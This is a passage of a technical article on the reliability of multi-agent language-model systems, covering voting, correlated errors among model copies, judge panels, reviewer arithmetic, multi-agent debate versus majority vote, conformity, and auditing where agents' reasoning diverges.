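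In a first attempt to make MAKER work without a given strategy, agents proposed ways to split multiplication problems, voted on the proposals, and then voted on the solutions. With enough votes, the system solved every problem with two five-digit numbers and 95% of those with six-digit numbers. This is encouraging, but answers in multiplication are also easy to compare.

### One hard step is enough

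The calculations so far use the same *p* for every step, but some steps are harder than others, and an agent with a high average accuracy may still usually get a particular step wrong. If an agent is right 99% of the time overall but only 40% of the time on one step, voting with a lead of 3 has a 23% chance of choosing the right answer for that step. A lead of 10 reduces the chance to under 2%.

Voting on separate questions has the same weakness. *Two Calls, Two Moments, and the Vote-Accuracy Curve of Repeated LLM Inference* (2026) models it by letting the chance of success vary between questions. Suppose an agent always answers the same 80% of two-choice questions correctly and guesses on the rest. Its average accuracy is 90%, the same as that of the voters in the first example, but a majority of three such agents is also right 90% of the time instead of 97.2%.

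Pushkin, at the Swiss university EPFL, and Abbé, at EPFL and Apple, found a puzzle where this happens. In Checkers Jumping, *n* red and *n* blue checkers swap sides on a narrow board with one empty cell, which takes (*n* + 1)² − 1 moves. As in MAKER, the prompt contained the strategy, each call made one move, and an answer needed a lead of 3 votes. The table gives the success rates for GPT-5.2. The last column refers to a remedy they call LEAD.

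| Checkers per side | Moves | No voting | Voting on each move | LEAD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 13 | 195 | 0% | 20% | 100% |
| 14 | 224 | 36% | 100% | 100% |
| 15 | 255 | 0% | 0% | 100% |
| 16 | 288 | 4% | 96% | 100% |
| 17 | 323 | 0% | 0% | 80% |

Even with voting, GPT-5.2 never solved the 255-move puzzle, which has 15 checkers per side. It got a few of the moves wrong more than half the time, and one such move is enough to ruin the run. Length wasn't the problem, since the model almost always solved the puzzle that took 288 moves.

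In these failures, the model usually chose the right move but miscounted a long row of identical checkers when it wrote out the new board. In the Towers of Hanoi each disk has its own number, and Pushkin and Abbé suspect that numbering the checkers would help. A practical system would have ordinary software update the board, but they ruled this out because they wanted to study the model's own abilities. It therefore seems worth looking at the steps that fail before adding voters, since some may have a simple fix.

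LEAD gives the model a little more context on difficult moves. The system first collects some votes on the next move alone. If they all agree, it makes that move. Otherwise, it has the model predict eight moves at a time, starting from both the current position and the previous one, and discards any prediction that contradicts the move already made. Each remaining prediction then counts as a vote for the current move it contains. This helps because GPT-5.2 often got a hard move right partway through a longer sequence, even though it got the same move wrong when it had to start there.

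So agents that see only one step can also have too little context. More context does not always help, however. With another model, Qwen3-235B, and 14 checkers per side, simple voting succeeded in every run and LEAD in 84%. With GPT-5.2, LEAD also used about five times as many tokens as voting on most of these puzzles, and 21 times as many on the longest, where the first votes often agreed on a wrong move. That agreement would have kept LEAD from looking ahead, so Pushkin and Abbé had to increase the number of first votes from 17 to 70 to make sure that at least one disagreed.

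### When a check is available

Voting is useful when no program can reliably check whether a step is right. If one can, an agent can retry the step until it passes. At 99% accuracy, this takes an average of 1.01 attempts per step, compared with 4.1 votes when voting continues until one answer leads by 4. Retrying also works for an agent that is right only 40% of the time. It needs 2.5 attempts on average, whereas voting would make its accuracy worse. In Zhao and colleagues' analysis, a perfect check removes the logarithmic factor, so the number of calls grows in proportion to the number of steps.

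When checks are slow or expensive, it may be better to check only every few steps and go back to the last good position when something is wrong. Longer intervals mean fewer checks but more repeated work after an error. Zhao and colleagues derive a formula for the best interval. In experiments with GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released in September 2026, the formula gave the cheapest interval at every price they tried.

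They also gave GPT-6 Astra chains of mathematics problems. Solving a whole chain in one call required much less input than solving it step by step, but was less reliable. So small steps still seem to help a recent, very capable model, at least on that kind of task.

A check for the builders' type file is easy to write. A short program can try to store every existing customer number as an integer, and it will fail at the first one that contains a letter, even if three agents have voted for integers.

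## Independence: why copies of a model make the same mistakes

Suppose three agents vote that customer numbers are integers, and all three are wrong. If each agent errs independently on one question in ten, all three should be wrong on one question in a thousand. They will all be wrong much more often if they read the same page of records, on which no customer number contains a letter, or if they run on the same model, and it tends to assume anything called a number is an integer.

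The 97.2% accuracy of a majority vote among three agents who are each right 90% of the time assumes that their errors are independent, meaning that one agent's error does not make another's more likely. Suppose instead that on 40% of questions all the agents give the same copied answer, which is wrong 10% of the time, and that they answer the rest independently. The majority of three is then wrong on 0.4 × 10% + 0.6 × 2.8% of questions, or 5.7%, about twice as often as before. With nine voters the majority is wrong on 4.1%, compared with less than 0.1% if all their answers were independent. Adding more voters cannot bring the error rate below 4%, because they would all give the same answer on the copied questions.

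### Twenty-seven programs from one specification

Engineers met this problem long before language models, in N-version programming, where several teams write the same program separately and a vote among the versions decides the output. Knight and Leveson, in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986), tested whether programs written separately also fail independently.

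Knight and Leveson had 27 students at two American universities each write a program from the same specification, without discussing it with each other. The program had to decide from radar data whether to launch an interceptor at a missile. Each version first had to pass its own set of 200 random tests, so that the testing would not remove the same mistakes from every version. Knight and Leveson then ran all 27 versions on a million random inputs and compared the outputs with those of a reference program that had already been through several million tests.

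Six of the 27 programs never failed, and 23 were right on more than 99.9% of inputs. But failures coincided substantially more often than they would if independent, and on some inputs eight programs failed together. Knight and Leveson rejected independence at the 99% confidence level (quoted on the blog of Ganssle, editor of *The Embedded Muse*). The likely cause is that parts of the problem were hard for everyone, since the students gave surprisingly similar answers when asked which parts were hardest. Some supporters of N-version programming attacked the experiment, and Knight and Leveson accused them of describing it inaccurately in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*.

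In *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026) repeated the experiment with AI agents as the programmers. They used 23 models and three programming languages, and 48 of the 69 resulting programs passed the 200 tests. At least two programs failed together on 429 of the million inputs, compared with about 115 expected if failures were independent. Many of these shared failures came from hard or ambiguous parts of the specification.

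Voting still helped, cutting the average number of failures from 387 inputs for a single program to 131 for a majority of three. But 11,844 of the 17,296 possible groups of three never failed, so the other 5,452 must have failed on an average of about 416 inputs each, which is more than the average single program. Voting removed the failures when the programs in a group failed on different inputs, and seems to have helped little when two of them failed on the same ones.

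### The effective number of votes

The error correlation, ρ, measures how strongly two voters' errors coincide. If each voter errs with probability *e*, then

ρ = (P(both err) − *e*²) / (*e*(1 − *e*))

The correlation ρ between two voters' errors is 0 if they err independently and 1 if they always err together. If each voter has error rate *e*, independent voters both err with probability *e*². With *e* = 10% and ρ = 0.4, both err on 4.6% of questions instead of 1%, so when one errs, the other also errs 46% of the time.

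To work out how much an extra vote is worth, consider the share of voters that err, and how much this share varies from question to question. Let *X*ᵢ be 1 if voter *i* errs and 0 otherwise. Each *X*ᵢ has variance *e*(1 − *e*), and each pair of voters has covariance ρ*e*(1 − *e*). With *N* voters there are *N* variances and *N*(*N* − 1) covariances to add up, and dividing the total by *N*² gives

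Var(share) = *e*(1 − *e*) × (1 + (*N* − 1)ρ) / *N*

For *M* independent voters, the variance would be *e*(1 − *e*)/*M*. The two are equal when

*M* = *N* / (1 + (*N* − 1)ρ)

This *M* is the effective number of votes, and *Odds Law* (2026) obtains it the same way. Nine voters with ρ = 0.4 count as 9/4.2, or about 2.1, independent voters. As *N* grows, *M* approaches 1/ρ, so at this correlation no panel counts as more than 2.5 independent voters.

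Copies of one model can be correlated without influencing one another at all. As Fortuna and Bertalanič (2026), in *Multi-agent Scaling Across Disjunctive and Compensatory Tasks*, point out, separate runs of a model on the same question can be treated as independent draws from the same distribution of answers. Their errors still coincide, because every copy finds the same questions hard. If *e*ₖ is the chance of an error on question *k* and *e* is the average, then

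ρ = Var(*e*ₖ) / (*e*(1 − *e*))

The effective number of votes measures how much the vote share varies, not how often the majority is wrong. *Attention Tax, Handoff Tax* (Anchan and Sen, 2026) shows that the same error rate and the same ρ can produce a range of results. In these three invented cases, each voter errs 10% of the time and ρ = 0.4.

| How the errors fall | Error rate of a very large majority |
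|---|---|
| On 22% of questions, each voter errs 46% of the time; on the rest, never | 0% |
| On 40% of questions, all voters copy one answer; on the rest, they answer independently | 4% |
| On 18% of questions, each voter errs slightly more than half the time; on the rest, 1% of the time | 18% |

In the last case, voting nearly doubles the error rate, because the copies slightly favour a wrong answer and the vote makes that answer almost certain to win. The formula therefore shows that a panel holds less information than its size suggests, but a designer has to test the vote itself to learn how accurate it is.

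### Two models, one wrong answer

Using different models does not eliminate shared errors. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg et al., 2025) compared 71 models on one set of multiple-choice questions and 349 models on another. For each pair of models, it measured how often their answers matched on the questions both got wrong. In the first set, each question has three wrong options, so random errors would match a third of the time, but the models' errors matched 60% of the time. In the second, where most questions have nine wrong options, they matched 42% of the time, compared with 13% for random errors.

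This match rate differs from ρ, which does not depend on what the wrong answers are. A vote is most likely to go wrong when both are high.

Pairs of models from the same developer matched more often, by 2.2 percentage points on the first set and 6.6 on the second. This is unsurprising, because a developer's models tend to share training data and methods, and one may be built from another. Two of Meta's Llama models, one of which extends a text-only model to read images, gave the same wrong answer 97% of the time when both erred.

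Accuracy mattered more on the first set. Two models that were each one standard deviation more accurate than average matched about 13.5 percentage points more often than an average pair. Kim, Garg and colleagues suggest that models may be converging on similar internal representations, but their data can't establish this. Alternatively, accurate models may get the easy questions right, so the questions they miss tend to have a tempting wrong option.

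The answer key may also be wrong, in which case models that give the right answer are all marked wrong and their errors appear correlated. Fortuna and Bertalanič suspected this in a set of rough-estimation problems, some of which had absurd reference answers. When they removed the suspect problems, the average correlation between different models' errors fell from 0.63 to 0.41. Some of that fall was inevitable, though, because they identified the suspect problems by how far the models' typical estimate was from the reference.

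### When wrong answers scatter

When wrong answers vary, the right one needs only a plurality, so a vote can often still succeed even if most agents are wrong. Anchan and Sen concede this limitation of their model, which in effect treats all wrong votes as votes for the same answer.

How far this helps depends on the match rate, *m*. If the wrong answers get shares *w*₁, *w*₂ and so on of the wrong votes, two wrong votes match with probability

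*m* = *w*₁² + *w*₂² + …

This sum lies between the square of the largest share and the largest share itself, so the most popular wrong answer gets between *m* and √*m* of the wrong votes. At a match rate of 42%, that is between 42% and 65%, and the right answer needs somewhere between 30% and 39% of all votes to win. At a match rate of 60%, it needs somewhere between 38% and 44%. These figures are rough because the match rate differs from question to question, but they suggest that scattering the wrong votes helps a fair amount with ten options, less with four, and not at all on a yes-or-no question, where there is only one wrong answer.

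Models can agree on the same wrong answer. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time. A majority vote among 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, compared with 90.5% for the best single model. At least one of the 15 was right on 98.4% of questions, but voting could not identify which one.

Scattering also can't help when a model's most common answer is wrong, because adding copies only makes that answer more certain to win. Fortuna and Bertalanič ran up to 30 copies of each of 13 small and mid-sized open models on mathematics, science and general-knowledge questions. Going from two copies to 30 raised the accuracy of the plurality answer by 0.3 to 1.3 percentage points, depending on the benchmark.

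These gains may understate how much voting can help current models, because the prompt required the models to answer before explaining. Two of the 13 models reasoned before answering anyway, and for these two, voting among 30 copies scored 7.2 and 2.8 points higher than a single copy.

### Nine judges

Developers often have a panel of models grade the work of other models. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, tested such a panel on 1,000 items from each of three datasets. The panel had nine models, including GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, from seven developers. In MNLI and SNLI, a judge decides whether one sentence implies another, contradicts it or does neither. In AlphaNLI, it chooses the more plausible of two explanations. A hundred people had labelled each item, and their most common answer counted as correct.

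| Dataset | ρ | Effective votes | Panel accuracy | Best single judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNLI | 0.39 | 2.2 | 72.0% | 71.8% |
| SNLI | 0.35 | 2.4 | 77.7% | 84.2% |
| AlphaNLI | 0.33 | 2.5 | 88.7% | 91.2% |

Kohli estimates that independent judges with the same individual error rates would have reached about 94% accuracy by majority vote on MNLI. Even when all nine judges gave the same answer, they were right only 90.9% of the time. The first five judges supplied 1.96 effective votes, and the other four added 0.22.

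Giving better judges more weight barely helped. Kohli tried two approaches, weighting judges by their accuracy and using an established statistical method to estimate each judge's reliability. Neither closed more than 11% of the gap between the panel's performance and the performance predicted for independent judges, even when the correct answers were used to set the weights. Weights can reduce the influence of a poor judge, but if all nine make the same mistake, no set of weights will produce the right answer.

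Comparing the panel with the best judge is somewhat unfair, because a user wouldn't know in advance which judge was best. The panel beat the average judge, which scored 67.5% on MNLI, by 4.5 points. Some of the shared errors may also be reasonable readings. If 55 people say "neither" and 45 say "contradicts", nine models that answer "contradicts" are all marked wrong. But Kohli also found about two effective votes on RewardBench, where the judge picks the better of two responses, so ambiguous sentences probably don't fully explain the shared errors.

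### A correlation of 0.99

*The Six Sigma Agent*, by Patel and colleagues at the company Lyzr, is far more optimistic. It claims that 11 agents that each err 5% of the time can meet the six sigma manufacturing standard of 3.4 defects per million, even with a correlation of about 0.99. That can't be right, because at that correlation the agents are nearly always wrong together, so 11 of them should fail about as often as one.

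Their own bound leads to the same conclusion. If *I* is the failure rate of the vote with independent errors, then

failure rate ≤ (1 − ρ)*I* + ρ × 0.05

At ρ = 0.99, the second term alone is 4.95%, more than 14,000 times the target. If all agents share one outcome with probability ρ and otherwise err independently, as the proof assumes, the bound is the actual failure rate.

The mistake seems to be in the algebra. Setting the bound equal to a target *t* and solving for ρ gives

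ρ = (*t* − *I*) / (0.05 − *I*)

but the published formula has 0.05 − *t* on top, which amounts to one minus the right answer. With 11 agents, no correlation is low enough, because *I* is 5.8 per million and already exceeds the target. With 13 agents, the number that the same work recommends for this error rate, *I* is about 1 per million and the largest correlation that the bound allows is about 0.00005.

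Patel and colleagues also report a ρ of about 0.08 between models from different developers. For that ρ, the bound is about 0.4%, or 4,000 failures per million, but they report 3.4 per million. These figures can be reconciled if the errors coincide in a less harmful way than the proof assumes, as in the first row of the invented cases. But confirming a rate that low would take roughly a million actions with known right answers, and a formula that assumes independence can't replace that test.

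### How many approvals to require

Many panels decide whether to approve something, such as a change to a program, and the designer can require more than a majority. Even a unanimity rule can offer little protection if the reviewers make the same mistakes. Suppose each of five reviewers approves 20% of bad changes. If they judge independently, all five will approve about one bad change in 3,000. If they share a single judgement on 40% of changes and judge independently on the rest, all five will approve about 8% of bad changes.

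In *State-dependent error correlations shape voting thresholds in committees of AI agents*, Li and Hai (2026) show how to choose the number of approvals to require, based on how common bad proposals are, how harmful each kind of mistake is, and how strongly reviewers' errors are correlated. This correlation may differ between good and bad proposals. If reviewers err together more often on bad ones, unanimous approval can be weaker evidence of quality than a closer vote.

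One study collected 174,384 votes from 28 models on whether to accept factual claims, mathematical solutions, programs and answers to questions that invite a common misconception. Half of the items were used to choose thresholds and the other half to test them. Majority voting gave an average loss of 60.3, where the loss weights wrong acceptances and wrong rejections by their seriousness. A threshold that used these weights but assumed the models erred independently reduced the loss to 52.5, and one that also accounted for correlations reduced it to 50.8. Most of the reduction therefore came from weighting the two kinds of mistake, which a designer can do without measuring any correlation.

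### More voters or more thinking

Instead of paying for *N* votes, a designer can let one agent think *N* times as long. In Anchan and Sen's model, longer thinking lowers an agent's error rate towards a floor, *f*, below which it never falls. The error rate of a vote also has a floor, which comes from shared errors. With a large enough budget, the option with the lower floor wins. In the case where the voters copy one answer with probability ρ, the floor of the vote is ρ*e*, so voting wins if

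ρ*e* < *f*

In the example, an agent errs 16.1% of the time on the basic budget, and longer thinking can reduce that to 8% at best. Voting produces fewer errors than longer thinking if ρ is below 0.08/0.161, or about 0.5, and more if ρ is higher.

This theorem applies to a simplified model and assumes that extra thinking never makes an answer worse. Anchan and Sen's experiment tested a different part of their theory, and *f* is hard to measure. Still, the correlations Fortuna and Bertalanič measured between copies averaged 0.78, and 0.66 for the two models that reasoned before answering. If those values are typical, an agent would often do better to think longer than to vote with copies of itself, unless more thinking would barely improve its answer.

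### What makes errors less alike

Using models from different developers has the best evidence of the remedies that only change who votes. Li and Hai found that three runs of one model were hardly better than one. They also estimated a "latent" correlation, between hidden scores that their theory places behind the yes-or-no votes. It averaged 0.84 between runs of the same model and about 0.6 between open models from different families. (These figures are not values of ρ and can't go into the formula for effective votes.)

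Combining models from different developers works better for estimates than for questions with a single right answer. Fortuna and Bertalanič combined five such models. On questions with one right answer, the team scored 7.8 points above its average member but 2.5 points below its best. On rough estimates, the team's average had about a quarter less error than the typical member and beat even the best member, because one model's overestimate can cancel another's underestimate. Thirty copies of one model tend to miss in the same direction, so averaging their answers cancels much less error.

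A developer's name is an unreliable guide to which models will make different mistakes. In *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026), different models' errors on estimation problems had a correlation of 0.59, so 30 votes were equivalent to only 1.65 independent votes. Errors were not distinguishably more alike among models from the same family than among models from different families. A designer would do better to measure which models fail together on a sample of the real task.

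There is less evidence that using different prompts helps. *Model Capability Dominates* (2026) reports that telling one agent to start with small cases and another to work backwards did not help on competition mathematics. Raising the temperature, which makes a model's choice of words more random, can lower ρ without improving the vote. When Fortuna and Bertalanič raised it for one model, the model gave more kinds of wrong answer and the plurality was right no more often. Patel and colleagues report that varying the temperature reduced ρ from 0.42 to 0.18, but that drop alone does not show a benefit.

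Giving agents different information addresses the problem more directly. Anchan and Sen cite a proof that, without new signals from outside, a network of agents can't do better than one ideal decision-maker with all their information. If each of three agents reads a different part of the customer records, there is a better chance that one of them sees a number with a letter in it. But if only one does, a majority vote would reject the right answer by two to one. One counterexample should be enough to decide the answer, so the agents have to report what they found as well as how they vote.

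Ordinary software is the most promising source of independent checks, though none of these experiments compared such a check with a vote. In Fortuna and Bertalanič's results, at least one of 30 copies was right on 5 to 20 percentage points more questions than the plurality was, depending on the benchmark, so a perfect check could gain that much over a vote. A real check will gain less, particularly if a model designs it. A program that tries to store every existing customer number does not rely on the model's assumption that they are all integers, but if the same model makes up the test data, it may well include only integers.

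## Peer correction: when agents check and argue with one another

No short program can check whether Builder B's module fulfils its assignment or whether a research summary is fair, so designers often have other agents look for mistakes in this kind of work.

In the simplest design, a reviewer accepts or rejects a finished piece of work. This adds a second judgement, but it adds new facts only if the reviewer consults something the worker did not, such as the customer records. In a debate, several agents answer the same question, read one another's answers and reasons, and revise their own. An agent may meet an argument it had not thought of, but the debate adds no new facts unless the agents started with different documents. An auditor takes no part in the work. It compares the agents' reasoning at the point where it diverges, which adds a closer check of the step that decides between their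 answers.

### A reviewer's arithmetic

Suppose a worker gets 10% of its tasks wrong, and a reviewer catches 70% of the errors but also rejects 5% of the correct work. The table shows the results for 1,000 tasks.

| | Good | Wrong | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Produced | 900 | 100 | 1,000 |
| Accepted | 855 | 30 | 885 |
| Rejected | 45 | 70 | 115 |

Of the accepted work, 30/885 or 3.4% is wrong, about a third of the original error rate. The price is 45 good pieces that somebody has to redo. If the worker errs at rate *e* and the reviewer rejects a share *c* of wrong work and a share *f* of good work, then

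odds that accepted work is wrong = *e*/(1 − *e*) × (1 − *c*)/(1 − *f*)

The second factor, which describes the reviewer, is 0.3/0.95 here, or about 0.32. It is below 1 only if *c* is larger than *f*. A reviewer that rejects good and wrong work equally often reduces the amount of work that passes review without improving its quality.

The false alarms matter more as workers get better. If the worker gets only 1% of tasks wrong, the same reviewer catches 7 errors per 1,000 tasks and rejects about 50 correct results.

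The calculation assumes that the reviewer is equally likely to catch any error. A reviewer that runs on the same model as the worker will probably miss many of the worker's errors, because copies of a model tend to err on the same items. Suppose the reviewer misses 60 of the 100 errors for this reason and catches 70% of the other 40. Then 72 wrong pieces get through, and 7.8% of the accepted work is wrong instead of 3.4%. Adding a second reviewer that misses the same 60 errors lowers this only to 7.3% and rejects another 43 good pieces. If the two reviewers' misses were independent and neither was prone to miss those 60, the second would lower the error rate from 3.4% to 1.1%.

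A designer can estimate *c* and *f* by mixing known errors into finished work, although planted errors may be easier to spot than natural ones. This is worth doing because some checkers in Cemri and colleagues' traces checked nothing.

### Debate against a plain vote

Debate among language models became popular after Du, Li and colleagues reported in *Improving Factuality and Reasoning in Language Models through Multiagent Debate* (2023) that it improved reasoning and factual accuracy. The models revise their answers over a few rounds, and the most common answer becomes the final one.

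A debate of this kind also includes a vote, which could produce the improvement without any discussion. In *Debate or Vote*, Choi, Zhu and Li (2025) separated voting from discussion by taking a vote among five agents before they read anything from one another. The table gives average accuracy on seven benchmarks.

| | Qwen2.5-7B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|
| One agent | 72.1% | 62.0% |
| Five agents, vote without discussion | 76.9% | 72.4% |
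| Five agents, two rounds of debate, then vote | 73.8% | 69.3% |
| Five agents, five rounds of debate, then vote | 70.5% | 67.6% |

Voting without discussion did best, and longer debates did worse than short ones. For Qwen, though, the vote beat the two-round debate only because of one benchmark, simple arithmetic, on which the vote scored 99% and the debate 76%. On the other six, the two practically tied (73.2% and 73.4%). With Llama, the vote still led by 2.5 points on those six. Both models are small and date from 2024. When Choi and colleagues tested a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model on two of the benchmarks, debate and voting scored about the same.

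### Why discussion may leave the odds unchanged

To explain these results, Choi and colleagues treat an agent's belief as something like an urn of coloured balls, with one colour for each possible answer. The agent answers by drawing a ball and putting it back. When it reads a peer's answer, it adds a ball of that answer's colour.

Suppose the urn holds six balls for the right answer and four for a wrong one, so the agent is right 60% of the time. It now reads one answer from a peer with an identical urn. That answer is right with probability 0.6, which makes the urn 7 right balls out of 11, and wrong with probability 0.4, which makes it 6 out of 11. On average, the agent's new chance of being right is

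0.6 × 7/11 + 0.4 × 6/11 = 0.6

which is where it began. Any one discussion may move the agent towards the truth or away from it, but the two cancel out on average. Mathematicians call a quantity with this property a martingale. The theorem holds whenever an agent's belief in the right answer equals the average belief of the agents it reads, as it does for identical agents that all read one another.

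The theorem is about an individual agent's chance of being right, and discussion can still make a majority vote less accurate. If five agents are each right 60% of the time and err independently, their majority is right 68% of the time. If they first talk until they all agree, and the discussion favours neither side, the group is right only 60% of the time, because their errors now coincide. When agents are usually wrong, talking until they agree helps, because a majority vote of their independent answers would be wrong more often than a single agent.

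The urn model's weak point is its assumption that agents count answers without weighing the reasons for them. A right answer with a clear proof and a wrong answer with a bad proof each add one ball to the urn. The model's conclusion follows almost directly from this assumption. The model also needs a fixed list of possible answers, and *Creative Generation via Multi-Agent Debate* (2026) points out that creative writing has no such list.

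*Efficient Multi-Agent Reasoning via Confidence-Guided Adaptive Debate* (2026) discusses the theorem alongside one by Hu and colleagues that seems to contradict it. Their theorem says that debate can beat a vote if some agent starts with the correct answer and the others become more likely to be correct after seeing it. Both theorems can be true because they make different assumptions about how agents respond to a correct answer.

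In a further experiment, Choi and colleagues let any agent that had once given the right answer keep it for the rest of the debate. Average accuracy with Qwen after five rounds rose from about 71% to 82.9%. No real system can do this, because it requires knowing the right answer. They also tested two realistic versions. In one, agents kept an answer that matched the majority's, and in the other, they sometimes switched to the majority's answer. Both beat ordinary debate, but neither averaged more than 76.3%, slightly below the plain vote.

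### Do agents recognise a better argument?

In *When Debate Helps*, Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested this with two small models, Qwen3-4B and OLMo-3-7B. They took right and wrong explanations of equal length from earlier debates, removed every mention of the answer, and showed them to an agent. The agent favoured the right answer more after reading the right explanation than after reading the wrong one, for both models on both benchmarks. So these agents respond to the content of an argument, contrary to the urn model.

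That doesn't yet make debate better than voting, because discussion can also talk a group out of a right answer. Zhao, Zhang and colleagues write the balance as

gain = *HR* + *NI* − *VL*

Here *V* is the share of questions that the first vote gets right, *H* the share that it gets wrong although some agent had the right answer, and *N* the share for which no agent had the right answer. *R* and *I* are the fractions of *H* and *N* that discussion corrects, and *L* is the fraction of *V* that it makes wrong. Suppose, for illustration, that *V* is 70%, *H* 15% and *N* 15%. If discussion corrects 40% of *H* and 5% of *N* but makes 5% of *V* wrong, accuracy rises by 6 + 0.75 − 3.5 = 3.25 percentage points. If it makes 10% of *V* wrong instead, accuracy falls by 0.25 points.

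With Qwen3-4B and a matched budget, ordinary debate among four agents averaged 74.8% accuracy across eight question sets, against 71.6% for a vote among 20 separate answers. More than three-quarters of this difference came from one set of 60 moral questions, on which debate scored 50% and voting 30%. On the other seven sets, debate led by an average of 0.8 points.

A separate test gives better evidence that the discussion itself had an effect. When Zhao, Zhang and colleagues applied their final judging step to the answers from before any discussion, accuracy rose from 76.1% to 76.5%. After two rounds of discussion, it was 78.3%. The older Qwen2.5-3B gained nothing from debate under the same procedure as Qwen3-4B. The martingale may therefore be a fair description of some models but underestimate how much others, particularly newer ones, gain from debate.

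### Giving in to the majority

An agent that changes its answer after reading its peers' responses might have changed it anyway. Hao, Wu and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Not All Flips Are Conformity* with five GPT-4o agents answering multiple-choice questions. Where the agents disagreed, they changed 37% of their answers when they had to reconsider without seeing their peers' responses.

When agents saw their peers' choices without the reasons, they switched to a peer's answer for 29% of the answers they had kept after reconsidering, or 960 times. These switches did almost as much harm as good, turning 295 right answers wrong and 349 wrong answers right. The other 316 replaced one wrong answer with another.

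Reading peers' full reasoning made individual agents a little more accurate but did not improve the majority vote. Over 4,900 questions, the majority was right 77.35% of the time whether agents had exchanged full reasoning or reconsidered alone. Compared with reconsidering alone, the exchange corrected 107 majority answers, made 107 others wrong, and used 57% more tokens.

In another test, Hao and colleagues chose the peers' answers themselves. When all four peers were wrong, an agent was right 5.6% of the time. This rose to 14.0% with one right peer among the four, 61.2% with two, and 89.2% with three. A single right peer therefore had some influence, but adding a second had a much larger effect. GPT-4o is an old model, and models vary greatly in how readily they change their answers. When reconsidering alone, DeepSeek-V4-Flash changed 12% of its answers and Qwen3-Plus changed 74%.

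In *Can LLM Agents Really Debate?*, Wu, Li and Li (2025) also found that pressure from a majority kept agents from correcting errors. Their agents solved logic puzzles in which some characters always lie. The models' ability and the team's variety mattered most, while changing the order of discussion or showing agents one another's confidence helped little.

An agent that gives in to its peers may not have been persuaded. In *Silent Dissent* (2026), scripted peers unanimously asserted a wrong answer, and agents that went along with them still represented their original premise in their internal activations. A consensus at the end of a debate can therefore overstate how much the agents actually agree. An easy precaution is to save each agent's answer before it reads any others, so that the system can still count the independent votes.

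### Where discussions break down

Pitre, Hou and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Communication Failures in Multi-Agent LLM Systems*, collected 7,300 runs in which teams of open-weight models wrote code or answered questions on subjects including medicine, finance and ethics. They examined the 3,211 runs that ended with a wrong answer after more than one round, and used language models to help sort what had gone wrong into six broad categories. Failures to recover from an error appeared in 94.9% of these runs, and faulty ways of reaching agreement in 83.4%.

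The first figure is less informative than it seems, because a team that makes a mistake, has a chance to fix it and still ends up wrong has failed to recover almost by definition. The comparison with successful debates is more useful. Of 500 debates that ended with the right answer, 91.2% also contained at least one error. Mistakes in reasoning were equally common in both groups (35%), but agents agreed too early in 20% of the successful debates and 71% of the failed ones. Some of that gap may come from the labelling, because the models that labelled the successful debates did not know the outcome, while the procedure for labelling the failed ones took the failure as its starting point.

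New errors peaked in the second round, when agents first read one another's answers. The next table compares the first majority with the final answer, as a share of all debates outside programming.

| | Final answer right | Final answer wrong |
|---|---|---|
| First majority right | 35.0% | 3.6% |
| First majority wrong | 20.7% | 40.6% |

Debate tends to preserve the majority's answer, as Pitre and colleagues conclude, but in the same data discussion corrected far more wrong majorities than it spoiled right ones. Most of the corrections do not seem to have come from an agent that was right from the start persuading the others. In 5.8% of debates such an agent was in the minority and the group adopted its answer, while in 13.5% the group ended up wrong despite it. Larger teams did worse, with 2.5% and 17.7% for seven agents. Many of the corrections probably came from evidence found during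 the debate, since they were most common on medical questions, where teams could search textbooks.

Pitre and colleagues also tried to predict trouble one round ahead. Their program uses only the pattern of answers and stated confidence, such as how many agents disagree and who has just switched. It caught 69% of the cases in which agents agreed too early, and 60% of its warnings were correct. A language model that read the whole discussion scored 46% on both measures. The program did best at predicting that a team would fail to recover after an agent had answered "unknown" (74% caught, 88% of warnings correct), but a simple rule that warns whenever an agent answers "unknown" caught 92%, with 74% of warnings correct. Such warnings are useful prompts for a second look, but too unreliable to stop a run automatically.

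The agents' confidence was a poor guide to whether they were right. It rose by an average of 10.5 points, to 89%, in debates that ended with a wrong answer, and by 5.5 points in those that ended with a right one. To address this, Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Demystifying Multi-Agent Debate*, train agents to state a confidence from 0 to 10 that matches how often they are right, and to take account of the others' confidence. They show that if confident answers are more often right and count for more, belief drifts towards the truth instead of staying level. On six benchmarks, they report better results than voting when they combine this training with more varied first answers. Asking untrained agents how sure they are would probably not achieve the same.

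### Comparing the reasoning where it splits

When three agents give one answer and a fourth gives another, a majority vote picks the first answer without considering any agent's reasoning. In *Auditing Multi-Agent LLM Reasoning Trees Outperforms Majority Vote and LLM-as-Judge*, Yang, Li and colleagues (2026) have an auditor read only the places where the agents' explanations differ, because the full explanations are long and mostly agree.

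Their program, AgentAuditor, cuts each explanation into steps and merges steps that mean nearly the same thing, producing a tree that splits wherever the agents' reasoning diverges. At each split, the auditor reads the steps that led there and the next few steps on each branch, then picks the better-supported branch. In one example about ordering pizza, it rejected one branch for mixing up quantities from different sizes and another for counting a person who was not in the problem. Yang and colleagues also trained the auditor on pairs of right and wrong branches, chosen so that the more popular branch was not reliably the right one.

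The table shows how often each method gave the right answer on two sets of mathematics problems, GSM8K and the harder AMC.

| Method | GSM8K, majority right | GSM8K, only a minority right | AMC, majority right | AMC, only a minority right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Majority vote | 100% | 0% | 100% | 0% |
| A judge reads the full explanations | 89.6% | 6.7% | 83.3% | 72.7% |
| A model solves the problem again | 76.9% | 34.7% | 75.0% | 3.6% |
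| AgentAuditor | 97.3% | 65.4% | 91.7% | 81.8% |

Voting scores 0% or 100% because the problems were sorted by whether the majority was right. AgentAuditor chose the correct answer on most problems where only a minority of agents had it, and rarely rejected a correct majority answer. But correct majorities are much more common on GSM8K, so even a small loss there matters. For debating teams, the majority was right on about 84% of GSM8K problems, and losing 2.7% of those would lower accuracy by about 2.3 points. Overall accuracy still rose from 83.5% to 87.4%.

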